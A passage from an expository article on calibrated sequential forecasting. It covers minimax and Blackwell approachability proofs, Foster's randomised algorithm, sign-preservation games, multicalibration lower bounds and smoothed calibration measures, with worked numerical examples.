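| 10 | 50,000 | 1,581 | 51,581 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
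| 1,000 | 500 | 15,811 | 16,311 |

If m is the cube root of T, here 100, both terms equal $T^{2/3}/2$ and their sum is $T^{2/3}$, which is where the exponent 2/3 in the classical bound comes from. The best choice of m is about 159, but it lowers the bound only from 10,000 to about 9,450. With 100 values, the error per day is 0.01. Hart shows that about 677,000 days are enough to achieve this error, because the variance of a day's weather is well below 1/4 when rain is very likely or very unlikely.

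All this is for a Forecaster who knows Nature's strategy. The last step removes that advantage with the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Matching pennies shows how it works. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match. If the second player has to reveal the odds of choosing heads, the first can always win at least half the time by picking the likelier side. The minimax theorem then guarantees that the first player has one way of playing that wins at least half the time against *every* opponent, without any advance information. (It is to toss a coin.)

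The theorem implies that if Forecaster has a good reply to each strategy of Nature, then Forecaster has a single strategy that is good against all of them. Inferences of this form are usually invalid. As Hart remarks, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The inference is valid here because both players have finitely many strategies and can randomise among them. Without randomising, it fails even in matching pennies, where each choice has a winning reply but neither heads nor tails wins against both.

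The forecasting game is finite once the number of days and the grid are fixed. Forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that, without using $q_t$, keeps the expected error at or below about $T^{2/3}$ against every Nature, including adaptive ones. This is the same bound as when Forecaster knows $q_t$.

Honest rounding can't improve the exponent. If Nature spreads the chances of rain evenly between 0 and 1, each forecast value comes up about T/m times and the noise is of order √(mT). *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains that a forecaster can do better only by departing from the true chances in ways that make errors cancel, which is how Dagan and colleagues got slightly below $T^{2/3}$.

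### From existence to a method

Hart's proof shows that a good strategy exists, but not what it is. A computer could in principle find it by solving the whole game, but the number of strategies makes this difficult. Foster and Vohra count them for a forecaster who reacts only to past weather. A deterministic strategy must specify a forecast for every possible history. There is one history before the first day, two before the second and four before the third, for a total of $2^T - 1$ over $T$ days. With eleven possible forecasts, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, there are $11^{2^T - 1}$ deterministic strategies, which is more than $10^{1065}$ for ten days.

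A theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 avoids this by letting Forecaster solve a small problem each day. It concerns repeated games in which the payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The first player wants the average of these lists to approach a target set, and the second player wants to prevent it. Blackwell showed that if the target is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and has no dents or holes, the first player can force the average towards it if and only if, whenever the second player's odds are known, the first player has a reply whose expected payoff is in the target.

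*A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) derives calibration from Blackwell's theorem in about ten lines. For a yes-or-no event, each day's payoff is a list with one entry for each forecast value. If Forecaster announces the value p, the entry for p is p − y and all the others are zero. The average of these lists contains the gap at each value, per day, and the absolute values of its entries add up to the calibration error per day. The target is the set of lists whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most ε. To apply Blackwell's test, suppose that Nature's chance of rain is known to be q. Forecaster can announce a grid value within ε of q, and the expected payoff then has at most one nonzero entry, with absolute value at most ε, so it is in the target. The argument again relies on rounding a known chance to the grid, but this time only for one day at a time.

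Each day, Forecaster finds the point of the target closest to the current average and draws a flat boundary through it, at right angles to the line joining the two points. Forecaster then chooses odds for the next forecast that put the expected payoff on the boundary or on the target's side of it, whether or not it rains. Blackwell's proof shows that such odds always exist, and Forecaster can find them by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The distance between the average and the target then shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T.

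Forecaster has to draw its forecast at random and can't announce the average of the possible forecasts instead. If it is equally likely to draw 45% or 55%, the average is 50%, which goes into a different entry of the list, with a different history. As Mannor and Stoltz point out, always announcing the average would also make the method deterministic, and Nature could then defeat it.

Their proof also covers forecasts with more than two outcomes, such as dry weather, rain or snow. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, and the bound on the cumulative error rises too, from $T^{2/3}$ for two outcomes to $T^{3/4}$ for three, ignoring logarithmic factors.

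### Foster's algorithm, by hand

For two outcomes, Forecaster doesn't need a linear program. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives an algorithm simple enough to run by hand.

It divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and announces only their midpoints. With m = 5 the possible forecasts are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the 30% forecast, for example, stands for the interval from 20% to 40%. Each day has two steps:

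1. If the frequency of rain after some forecast value is inside that value's interval, announce that value. A value without any days yet counts as inside.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values such that it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Announce one of the two at random.

Step 2 can always find such a pair. The frequency of rain after a 10% forecast can't be below 0%, so if it is outside its interval, it must be too high. The frequency after a 90% forecast can't be above 100%, so if it is outside its interval, it must be too low. Somewhere between these two forecasts, a value with too much rain has a neighbour with too little.

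The probabilities depend on how far off each of the two values is. Let b be the boundary between their intervals, which is 40% for the values 30% and 50%. The excess e is the number of wet days among those with the lower forecast, minus b times the number of days with that forecast. The deficit d is b times the number of days with the higher forecast, minus the number of those days that were wet. Forecaster announces the lower value with probability d/(d + e) and the higher one with probability e/(d + e), so the value that is further off is less likely to be announced.

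Suppose that Nature, which cannot see the draw, follows the closest rule it can to its old one. It makes it rain if the forecast is more likely than not to be below one half, and keeps the day dry otherwise. On the first five days, Forecaster tries the unused values in order, from 10% to 90%. These forecasts involve no randomness, so Nature knows each one in advance. It makes it rain after 10% and 30%, and keeps the days dry after 50%, 70% and 90%. After five days, the calibration error is already 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 3.7.

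By day 6 every value is outside its interval, and Forecaster turns to the pair 30% and 50%. The excess is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the deficit is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. Forecaster therefore announces 30% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6. The next five days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of announcing 30% | Chance of announcing 50% | Nature's choice | Forecast drawn | Excess at 30% afterwards | Deficit at 50% afterwards |
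|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | dry | 50% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.43 | wet | 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | dry | 30% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | dry | 30% | none | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | wet | 30% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

After day 9, it has rained on one of the three days with a 30% forecast. That frequency is inside the interval, so on day 10 Forecaster announces 30% with probability 1, and Nature exploits this. Even so, the calibration error after ten days is only 3.8. Forecaster was lucky with the draws, but if Nature could have seen them, it would have added at least 2.5 to the error over the same five days, whatever the draws were.

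The odds make rain and dry weather equally harmless to Forecaster. If it rains on a day when Forecaster randomises, drawing the lower value increases that value's excess by 1 − b, while drawing the higher value reduces that value's deficit by 1 − b. If we weight each change by the size of the fault it affects, the expected harm is e × d/(d + e) × (1 − b) and the expected benefit is d × e/(d + e) × (1 − b), so they cancel. On a dry day, the excess shrinks by b or the deficit grows by b, and the expected harm and benefit cancel again.

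So the sum of the squared faults over all forecast values grows by at most 1 per day on average, whatever Nature does. After T days the sum is at most T on average, so the faults across m values add up to at most √(mT). A frequency inside its interval can still differ from the midpoint by up to 1/(2m), which adds at most T/(2m) to the calibration error. For a million days and a hundred values, the bound is 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000. This is somewhat worse than the 10,000 in Hart's proof, but the exponent is the same. Forecaster only has to keep two running counts for each value.

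The two forecasts in a draw are always neighbours. With a hundred values they are one percentage point apart, so Nature may know every forecast in advance to within a point. As Foster puts it, the randomisation hides only the last digit. (A judge who adopts a criterion that ignores such small differences can do without randomness altogether.)

Forecaster has to randomise over a finer grid of values as the record grows. V'yugin proved that if the values always stay at least a fixed distance apart, Nature can prevent the error per day from going to zero. If they are one percentage point apart, Nature can make the average error, over all forecasts on one side of one half, keep returning to about 0.0025 per day or more. A forecaster who knows the record's length $T$ in advance can choose a suitable grid at the start. When $T$ is unknown, Mannor and Stoltz divide the record into blocks, each twice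 as long as the one before, and start afresh in each block with a finer grid. Up to constant factors, a block of 512 days needs 8 values and a block of 262,144 days needs 64. The total error still grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

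## How small the calibration error can be made, overall and on subsequences

Foster's algorithm keeps the expected calibration error at order $T^{2/3}$ against any Nature, and for more than two decades nobody knew whether another method could do better. The only lower bound was $\sqrt{T}$, which comes from taking the outcomes to be fair coin tosses. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) raised it to $T^{0.528}$. Dagan and colleagues then raised it to $T^{0.54389}$ and also proved that some forecaster achieves $T^{2/3-\varepsilon}$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$, which they did not calculate. In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson proved the first upper bound with an explicit exponent below $2/3$.

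| Bound | Where it comes from | Error over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, $T^{0.5}$ | coin tosses | 1,000 |
| Lower, $T^{0.528}$ | Qiao and Valiant | 1,470 |
| Lower, $T^{0.54389}$ | Dagan and colleagues | 1,830 |
| Upper, $T^{0.662942288}$ | Dai and Fishelson | 9,500 |
| Upper, $T^{2/3}$ | Foster and Vohra | 10,000 |

The last column ignores constants, so it compares exponents and doesn't predict the error of a real record. For example, someone who says 50% for a million fair tosses should expect an error of about 400. The new upper bound is only 5% below the old one at a million rounds and doesn't fall to half of it until about 10⁸¹ rounds. Its interest is theoretical, because it shows that $T^{2/3}$ isn't a natural limit. The best exponent is still unknown, although *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) settled it at 1/2 for a more forgiving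 measure.

### When honest forecasts cost more

To beat $T^{2/3}$, a forecaster has to stop announcing the true chances. Suppose the chance of rain is 1% for 10,000 days, 2% for the next 10,000, and so on up to 100%. A forecaster who announces each day's true chance uses a hundred values, and at almost every value the number of rainy days differs randomly from the number forecast. These differences add up to an expected error of about 3,100. If the forecaster instead announces the average, 50.5%, on all million days, the random excesses and shortfalls are counted together and partly cancel, so the expected error is only about 330.

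A forecaster can also cancel an earlier calibration error with later forecasts. In another of Qiao and Valiant's examples, the first third of the days are fair coin tosses, the next third are all wet and the last third are all dry. The forecaster starts by forecasting 50%. If it has rained on less than half of the coin-toss days, the forecaster keeps forecasting 50%, even though rain is now certain, until it has rained on half of the days with that forecast, and then switches to 100%. If it has rained on more than half, the forecaster makes the same correction on the dry days. The final calibration error is zero, although the forecaster knew many of the forecasts were wrong.

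To force a large error, Nature has to prevent both tricks. It can counter merging by abandoning its plan early. After the first 250,000 days of the example with rising chances, the forecaster who always says 50.5% should have seen 126,250 wet days but has seen only about 32,500. Nature can now keep every remaining day dry, so that the deficit never shrinks. This works against any forecaster, because at every moment either the surpluses or the deficits make up at least half of the calibration error. Nature can preserve surpluses by making all later days wet, or deficits by making them all dry. It therefore only has to produce a large error at some point during the record.

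To keep the forecaster from repairing earlier errors, Nature can choose the next chance of rain so that repeating an old forecast increases its error. If it has rained too often after forecasts of 50%, Nature moves to 75%, and if it has rained too rarely, to 25%. It keeps halving the remaining interval in this way, so no earlier error can be repaired. But after about 20 halvings the interval is narrower than one in a million, and the forecaster can use a single value for everything that follows with almost no added error. Since the number of protected errors grows only like log T, this strategy raises the lower bound from √T to at most about √(T log T). To raise it further, Nature has to let the forecaster repair some errors so that it can preserve a larger number of others.

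### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant turned this trade-off into a board game. The board is a row of cells representing possible chances of rain, with the lowest on the left. In each round, a player called the pointer, playing Nature, chooses an empty cell, and a player called the labeler puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus means that it rained more often than forecast when the forecast was near that value, and a minus means that it rained less often. Choosing a cell also removes every minus to its left and every plus to its right. The pointer may stop the game at any time and tries to leave as many signs as possible on the board, while the labeler tries to leave as few as possible.

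Removing a sign represents repairing an earlier calibration error. Suppose there is a minus at 40%, meaning that too few of the days given that forecast were wet, and the chance of rain is now 70%. Forecasting 40% on these days adds more wet days than that forecast predicts, which reduces the deficit. If the sign at 40% were a plus, the same forecasts would add to the surplus.

Here is a game on seven cells.

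| Round | Cell chosen | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | | | | + | | | |
| 2 | 70% | | | | + | | − | |
| 3 | 60% | | | | + | + | − | |
| 4 | 80% | | | | + | + | | − |
| 5 | 70% | | | | + | + | − | − |

In the first three rounds the pointer always moves to the right of a plus and to the left of a minus, so no sign is removed. In general, this strategy preserves t signs in t rounds on a board of $2^t-1$ cells. After round 3, choosing any empty cell would remove at least one sign. For example, choosing 80% removes the minus at 70%.

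Qiao and Valiant's rules don't allow the pointer to choose a cell twice, so their version has no round 5. Dagan and colleagues' version, *sign preservation with reuse*, allows the pointer to return to a cell whose sign has been removed. It also lets the labeler choose which of the removable signs to remove. In round 5 the pointer returns to 70%, and the labeler can't remove any other sign, so four signs remain. The labeler's mistake was placing a minus at 80%. A plus there would have been removed when the pointer returned to 70%, leaving three signs.

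Nature turns a strategy for the pointer into weather by dividing the record into equal stretches, one per round, and keeping the chance of rain constant during each. If the forecaster is honest, random variation alone leaves a gap between forecasts and outcomes of about the square root of the stretch's length, and the direction of the gap determines the sign. Random variation in the weather therefore takes the labeler's role, and each surviving sign corresponds to a gap that the forecaster couldn't repair. If the forecaster's announcements are at least a cell's width from the truth for much of a stretch, a steady error builds up, and Nature can stop early and keep at least half of it.

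With r stretches and s surviving signs, the total error is about s√(T/r), which is greater than √T only if s is greater than √r. The halving strategy meets this condition, since s equals r, but it runs out of cells after a few rounds. Qiao and Valiant extended it by nesting boards. On 255 cells, the pointer can preserve eight signs in eight rounds. If each cell is replaced by a board of 255 cells, there are 65,025 cells in all, and the pointer can preserve at least 21 signs in 64 rounds, compared with a √r of 8. Repeated nesting gives the exponent 0.528. Nature can't use an unlimited number of cells, because dishonest forecasts add little error when cells are narrow. For a million days, the formula gives about 114 cells and only six stretches of some 170,000 days each, again ignoring constants.

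In Qiao and Valiant's construction, Nature watches the forecasts, but they conjectured that choosing cells at random would work about as well. Dagan and colleagues found such a strategy, in which the pointer ignores the signs. The strategy lets Nature draw the whole sequence in advance, and it gave the exponent 0.54389.

### How the forecaster uses the game

Dagan and colleagues' main discovery was that Forecaster can also use the game, by playing the labeler. As in Hart's proof, assume for now that Forecaster knows each day's chance of rain. If the chance is 60%, announcing 59% adds a surplus of 0.01 wet days per day on average, and announcing 61% adds an equal deficit. Over a long stretch this drift outweighs luck, so Forecaster can choose the sign of its own error. If the chance later falls to 55%, Forecaster can repeat 59% and reduce a surplus there by 0.04 wet days per day on average.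 Reusing 59% also avoids adding a new forecast value, and fewer values mean less noise.

Reuse matters because Nature can go back to a 60% chance of rain after Forecaster has repaired the error there. A labeling strategy for the original game does not handle this case. With reuse, Dagan and colleagues could derive both lower and upper bounds on calibration error from the game. If the pointer could preserve a fixed fraction of n signs on n cells in n rounds, Nature could force an error of order $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the labeler can instead hold the number of preserved signs to $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, Forecaster can achieve $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$.

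A labeler who always places a plus loses to a pointer who moves steadily from left to right, because every sign survives. The strategy of Dagan and colleagues splits the board in half and runs a copy of itself on each half, down to single cells. Dagan and colleagues wanted to show that at most $n^\alpha t^\beta$ signs of each type survive t rounds, with α + β below 1. If the pointer uses both halves equally, the limits for the halves add up to $2^{1-\alpha-\beta}$ times the limit for the whole board. With the exponents that Dai and Fishelson later used, this sum exceeds the whole-board limit by about 2.4%, and the labeler has to eliminate this excess at every split.

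The savings come from moves between the halves. A choice in the left half removes every plus in the right half, and a choice in the right half removes every minus in the left half. A pointer who keeps going back and forth therefore loses many signs of both types. A pointer who fills the left half first and then stays in the right half is harder to handle, because the first move to the right removes the minuses on the left but leaves the pluses. The labeler responds by favouring minuses in the right half from then on. It can add these minuses because the move has just removed so many, and placing fewer new pluses makes up for the old ones that survive. The labeler can't know whether the pointer will return to the left, so it guesses how long the current phase will last and starts again with a larger guess when necessary.

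Dai and Fishelson simplified this strategy from four phases to two, which let them search for good exponents numerically. Their labeler leaves at most about $n^{0.0083}t^{0.9575}$ signs. Ignoring the constant, that is about 620,000 signs after a million rounds on a million cells. They also found a more efficient way to turn the game into forecasts. With the same labeler, it improves the calibration exponent by nearly twice as much as the earlier conversion would have.

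All this assumes that Forecaster knows the chance of rain. Hart's minimax argument removes the assumption, but proves only that a suitable forecaster exists. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) replaces that argument with an algorithm. Each day, the algorithm estimates the chance of rain and passes the estimate to Dagan and colleagues' procedure as if it were the true chance. A correction based on Blackwell's theorem stops the differences between the estimates and the real outcomes from accumulating. The running time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$. For a million rounds, that is about 2 × 10²² steps, or more than 600,000 years at a billion steps per second. Foster's algorithm remains the practical choice because it needs only a few steps per round.

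### Odd days and days after rain

A forecaster can have a tiny calibration error and still make obvious mistakes. If it rains on every odd day and never on an even one, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, although it is off by 50 percentage points every day. A judge who checks only the odd days will see the error, because it rained on all of them.

In a less artificial example from Dawid's 1982 paper, a forecaster uses Laplace's rule in a town where 30% of days are wet. The forecasts settle near 30% and look well calibrated. Dawid suggests checking only the days that follow a wet day. If rain follows a wet day with probability 0.51, about 51% of those days will be wet, but the forecaster will have predicted about 30%.

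Dawid's theorem about coherent forecasters applies to any selection of days in which the judge decides whether to include each day before seeing its outcome. The judge may base the decision on the calendar, past weather or the forecast itself. A judge who could wait for the outcome might select only dry days and refute any forecaster. If the selection never ends, coherent forecasters must be certain that their average forecast on the selected days will match the frequency of rain on those days. Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the judge selects days with a forecast close to some number.

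With enough selections available, the judge can also test forecasters who disagree. If one forecaster's probability of rain is at least ten points above another's on infinitely many days, the judge can select exactly those days, and the frequency of rain on them can't match both forecasters' averages. Forecasts that meet the strict requirement in Dawid's 1985 paper must therefore agree in the long run.

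But a forecaster can pass many such checks without knowing how to predict the weather. If they announce 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one, their average forecast over all days matches the frequency of rain on every possible sequence, because each forecast is the previous day's outcome. They can pass on odd and even days separately by repeating the weather from two days earlier.

*Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) defines a checking rule as a procedure that uses past outcomes to decide whether to check the next day and which event to check. For any countable list of checking rules (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), the paper constructs a forecaster who passes all of them on every sequence of outcomes. The forecaster tracks the average error for each rule and chooses the next forecast to offset the accumulated errors. The method is crude when there are only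 two outcomes, such as rain and no rain. The forecaster adds up the errors of the rules that apply today, giving more weight to those that have applied less often, and announces 100% if on balance it has rained more than forecast and 0% if it has rained less.

The list can even contain every rule that a computer could carry out, but then no computer could produce the forecasts. Lehrer's result is compatible with Dawid's because a judge can't carry out the selection that compares two forecasters if one of them is uncomputable, so that selection needn't be on the list.

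These recipes succeed because the rules pool forecasts of 0% with forecasts of 100%. In alternating weather, the forecaster who repeats yesterday's outcome is wrong every day, and separating the forecasts by value reveals this. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, combined both kinds of check. They took any countable collection of subsequences, such as the odd days or the days after rain, and divided each one by forecast value. They proved that a forecaster can match forecasts and frequencies in every part, whatever the sequence. This forecaster has to randomise, because the checks include ordinary calibration.

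### Online multicalibration

Results about infinite records don't tell a judge how large the error may be after a thousand days. Computer scientists have asked this question under the name of online multicalibration. Each round begins with a context $x_t$, which contains whatever both players can see beforehand, such as the date, yesterday's weather or a patient's file. A group g assigns each round a weight between 0 and 1, and usually just 1 for "in the group" or 0 for "not in it". The weight may depend on the context and on the forecast. For a collection G of groups, the multicalibration error is

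$$\mathrm{MCerr}_T(G)=\max_{g\in G}\;\sum_{v}\left|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v} g(x_t,v)\,(p_t-y_t)\right|.$$

The sum over v is the ordinary calibration error, counting only rounds in the group, and the maximum is this error for the worst group. In a hundred days of alternating weather, constant forecasts of 50% have an error of 0 on the group of all days but 25 on the odd days and 25 on the even days, so the multicalibration error is 25.

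*Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online $\ell_1$-Multicalibration* (Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla, 2025) gives an algorithm with an error of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of groups has little effect on such bounds, because it enters only through the square root of its logarithm. Going from a hundred groups to ten thousand multiplies the bound by about 1.4. For cases with too many groups to go through one by one, the paper gives a second method that uses a separate optimisation procedure to find badly calibrated groups, but its bound is larger, of order $T^{3/4}$.

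Ordinary calibration and multicalibration both had upper bounds of $T^{2/3}$, apparently for the same reason. Dagan and colleagues then proved a smaller bound for ordinary calibration, so it was natural to expect one for multicalibration too.

### Three groups that leave no way out

In January 2026, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proved that it can't, at least when groups may depend on the forecast. The proof needs only three groups, and every round belongs to exactly one of them. The result holds even though the context reveals the true chance of rain each morning. That chance cycles through a grid of on the order of $T^{1/3}$ equally spaced values between 25% and 75%. For a million rounds, these could be the 51 whole percentages from 25% to 75%, each used about 19,600 times. Given these chances, whether it rains on one day is independent of whether it rains on the others.

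The groups compare the forecast with the chance that the forecaster has just been told:

- the overshoot group contains the rounds on which the forecast is above the true chance by at least η;
- the undershoot group contains the rounds on which it is below by at least η;
- the honest group contains all the other rounds.

The margin η is a small multiple of $T^{-1/3}$. Here it would be less than one percentage point, so a forecast that is honest when the chance is 60% can't also count as honest when the chance is 61%.

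If the forecaster announces the true chances, luck still leaves a gap at each of the 51 values, and the honest group's error is about 2,700. In general, this error is of order $T^{2/3}$, for the same reason as in Hart's bound.

A forecaster who cared only about ordinary calibration could say 50% every day. Days with a higher chance of rain would offset days with a lower chance, and the expected error would be about 380. But the overshoot group contains only the days on which the chance was below 50%, so nothing offsets them and the group's error is about 64,000.

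Trying to repair old errors fails for a similar reason. Suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days with honest forecasts of 60%, and the forecaster then forecasts 60% on days when the chance is 50%. These days belong to the overshoot group, so they add a new error there and do not reduce the honest group's surplus of rain at 60%.

Deviations smaller than η remain in the honest group, but they can change its error by at most ηT, which is too little to cancel the noise. Each larger deviation adds at least η on average to the error of the overshoot or undershoot group. If a fixed share of all rounds are dishonest, these two groups together have an error of at least that share of ηT, which is again of order $T^{2/3}$.

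The forecaster might try to choose when to be honest, for example by leaving the honest group whenever its running error at some value is near zero. The proof rules this out with a theorem about random walks. For each true chance of rain, the forecaster selects some of the days and skips others, using only the past. If the forecaster selects a fixed fraction of these days on average, the sum of the random errors on the selected days still has an expected size of order √n, where n is the number of days with that chance. This is because the variance of the sum grows with the number of selected days, and a bound on the sum's expected fourth power shows that the variance can't come only from very rare, enormous values.

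So every strategy leaves at least one group with an error of order $T^{2/3}$. This matches the upper bound for multicalibration up to logarithmic factors, whereas ordinary calibration has a smaller upper bound of $T^{0.663}$. Multicalibration is therefore strictly harder, even when there are only three disjoint groups and Nature fixes everything in advance and reveals the true chances.

### Groups that depend only on the context

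A few groups that ignore the forecast, such as odd days or days after rain, are much less demanding. With k such groups, each day belongs to one of at most $2^k$ combinations. If the groups are odd days and days after rain, for example, the four combinations are odd days after rain, odd days after a dry day, and the same two for even days. The forecaster knows the combination before making the forecast, and can run a separate copy of an ordinary calibration method for each. If one copy has an error of at most $T^c$ over T rounds, all of them together have at most

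$$2^k\left(\frac{T}{2^k}\right)^c = 2^{k(1-c)}\,T^c.$$

With c = 0.663, this multiplies the error by about 2 for three groups and about 10 for ten groups. The factor doesn't depend on T, so the exponent stays the same. The method can't handle the overshoot group, because the forecaster would have to know the forecast before choosing which copy should make it.

The method also fails if the number of groups grows with the length of the record. A million rounds could be spread over the combinations of just 20 groups with about one round in each, so no errors would cancel. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* showed that, for a collection of about $(\log T)^3$ context-only groups, every forecaster has an error of order $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, whatever its method.

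The context again reveals the average outcome, here for outcomes that are numbers between 0 and 1 and lie a quarter above or below that average. No single group can detect an overshoot, but several groups together can. Take four possible chances, from lowest to highest, and a forecast just above the lowest, which overshoots for that chance and undershoots for the other three. Write this pattern as (+ − − −). It is half of

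$$(+\,+\,-\,-)\;+\;(+\,-\,+\,-)\;+\;(+\,-\,-\,+)\;-\;(+\,+\,+\,+).$$

Each of the first three patterns splits the four chances into two groups of equal size that depend only on the context, and the last pattern is the group of all days. If the forecaster's error is small on every group, then the combination, which measures how far the forecasts are from the truth, must also be small. Such patterns are called Walsh functions. On a grid of m chances, every overshoot-undershoot pattern is a combination of Walsh functions with total weight at most order log m. The full set has about m Walsh functions, but a suitable selection of about $(\log T)^3$ approximates the combinations well enough.

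Low error on these groups therefore forces the forecaster to stay close to the true averages. That requires many different forecast values, and at most of them chance leaves a gap between the forecast and the average outcome. Avoiding forecast-dependent groups weakens the bound to $T^{2/3}/(\log T)^2$. At a million rounds the divisor is about 190. Ignoring constants, the bound exceeds $\sqrt{T}$ only from about $10^{20}$ rounds. Nobody yet knows the best exponent when the number of groups grows more slowly than $(\log T)^3$.

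### Easier sequences and more outcomes

These bounds are for the worst-case Nature, and real sequences are often easier. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that starts with a coarse grid of forecast values and divides it further only as the data require. It keeps the worst-case bound of $T^{2/3}$, but if the only group is the group of all rounds and the chance of rain never changes, its error is of order √T. If the chance is constant within each of J periods, the error is of order √(JT), or about 3,200 for ten periods in a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. The algorithm doesn't require advance information about which kind of sequence will occur.

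The worst case is much worse when each forecast covers more than two outcomes, such as which of several words comes next in a text. For n outcomes, *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible exponent for multicalibration as n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two outcomes, 3/4 for three and 11/12 for eleven. Over a million rounds, $T^{11/12}$ is about 316,000, or nearly a third of a unit of error per round, which is a very weak guarantee.

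The algorithm does better if the true probabilities vary in only a few ways. For example, they might be a mix of two fixed distributions over the eleven outcomes, in proportions that change every day. The possible probabilities then lie on a line, and the exponent of $T$ returns to 2/3 with an extra factor of $n^{1/3}$, so the error is about 22,000. If the probabilities never change, the error is of order $\sqrt{nT}$, or about 3,300. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

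## Smoothed criteria that need no randomness

Forecaster has to hide the last digit of each forecast from Nature only because the judge measures calibration error as if 49% and 50% were unrelated forecasts. If the judge instead treats them as nearly the same, Forecaster doesn't need randomness.

For the same reason, a tiny change in the forecasts can greatly change the calibration error, even without a hostile Nature. Suppose the weather alternates between dry and wet for 1,000 days. A forecaster who says 50% every day has a calibration error of zero. Another forecaster adds one millionth to that forecast on day 1, two millionths on day 2, and so on. No forecast repeats, so the error is about 500, or T/2 for T days.

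Qiao and Zheng (2024) note in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that pooling similar forecasts into bins only moves the jump to the edges of the bins. If one bin ends just below 50%, a forecaster who says 49.9999% on the wet days and 50% on the dry ones again has an error of about 500.

### Measures that ignore tiny changes

The smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced, gives each forecast value p a weight f(p) between −1 and 1. The judge multiplies each day's error by the weight of that day's forecast, adds up the results, and chooses the weights that make the total largest:

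$$\mathrm{smCE}=\max_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t),\qquad |f(p)-f(p')|\le|p-p'|.$$

Without the condition on the right, the judge could choose +1 or −1 separately for each forecast value, and the result would be the ordinary calibration error. The condition forces nearby forecasts to have nearly the same weight. Suppose there were 100 more wet days than predicted after forecasts of 30% and 100 fewer than predicted after forecasts of 31%. The calibration error is 200, but the weights of the two forecasts can differ by at most 0.01, so the smooth calibration error is only 1. If the shortfall came after forecasts of 50% instead, the weights could differ by 0.2 and the smooth calibration error would be 20.

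The calibration distance is the total amount by which someone would have to change the forecasts, in hindsight, to make them perfectly calibrated:

$$\mathrm{CalDist}=\min_{q}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|p_t-q_t|,$$

where q ranges over all perfectly calibrated lists of forecasts for the same outcomes. The forecaster who added millionths has a calibration distance of at most about 0.5, the cost of changing every forecast back to 50%. The calibration distance is never larger than the calibration error, because replacing each forecast value with the frequency that followed it makes the record calibrated and costs exactly the calibration error.

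The lower calibration distance also lets the judge divide a single day among several forecast values. Qiao and Zheng picture each day as a unit of mass, labelled wet or dry, that starts at that day's forecast on a line from 0 to 1. The judge moves mass along the line until, at every point q, a fraction q of the mass is wet. If $D_t(q)$ is the share of day t that ends up at q, then

$$\mathrm{LowerCalDist}=\min_{D}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{q}D_t(q)\,|p_t-q|,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t(q)\,(y_t-q)=0\ \text{ for every } q.$$

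For any record,

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{smCE}\;\le\;\mathrm{LowerCalDist}\;\le\;\mathrm{CalDist}\;\le\;\mathrm{calerr},$$

and the lower calibration distance is also at most twice the smooth calibration error.

Qiao and Zheng give a four-day example in which the measures differ widely. The forecasts are 47%, 47%, 53% and 53%, and the weather is dry, wet, dry and wet.

| Measure | Value | How it arises |
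|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.12 | There is a gap of 0.06 at each forecast value |
| Calibration distance | 0.12 | All four forecasts change to 50% |
| Lower calibration distance | at most 0.0068 | 11.3% of the wet day at 47% and 11.3% of the dry day at 53% move to 50% |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0036 | The weights are 0.03 at 47% and −0.03 at 53% |

Without dividing days, no smaller change achieves perfect calibration. Over four days, every possible frequency is a fraction with a denominator of at most 4. Apart from 1/2, the fractions nearest to 47% are 1/3 and 2/3, and moving even one forecast to either changes it by at least 0.137. If days can be divided, the judge can leave one dry day and 0.887 of a wet day at 47%, which makes exactly 47% of that mass wet.

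The ratio between the two distances grows without limit as the forecasts move closer to 50%. But Qiao and Zheng proved that the difference between them is at most a constant times √T. In a long record with an error well above √T, each distance is therefore a good approximation of the other. This is useful because a computer can find the lower distance efficiently.

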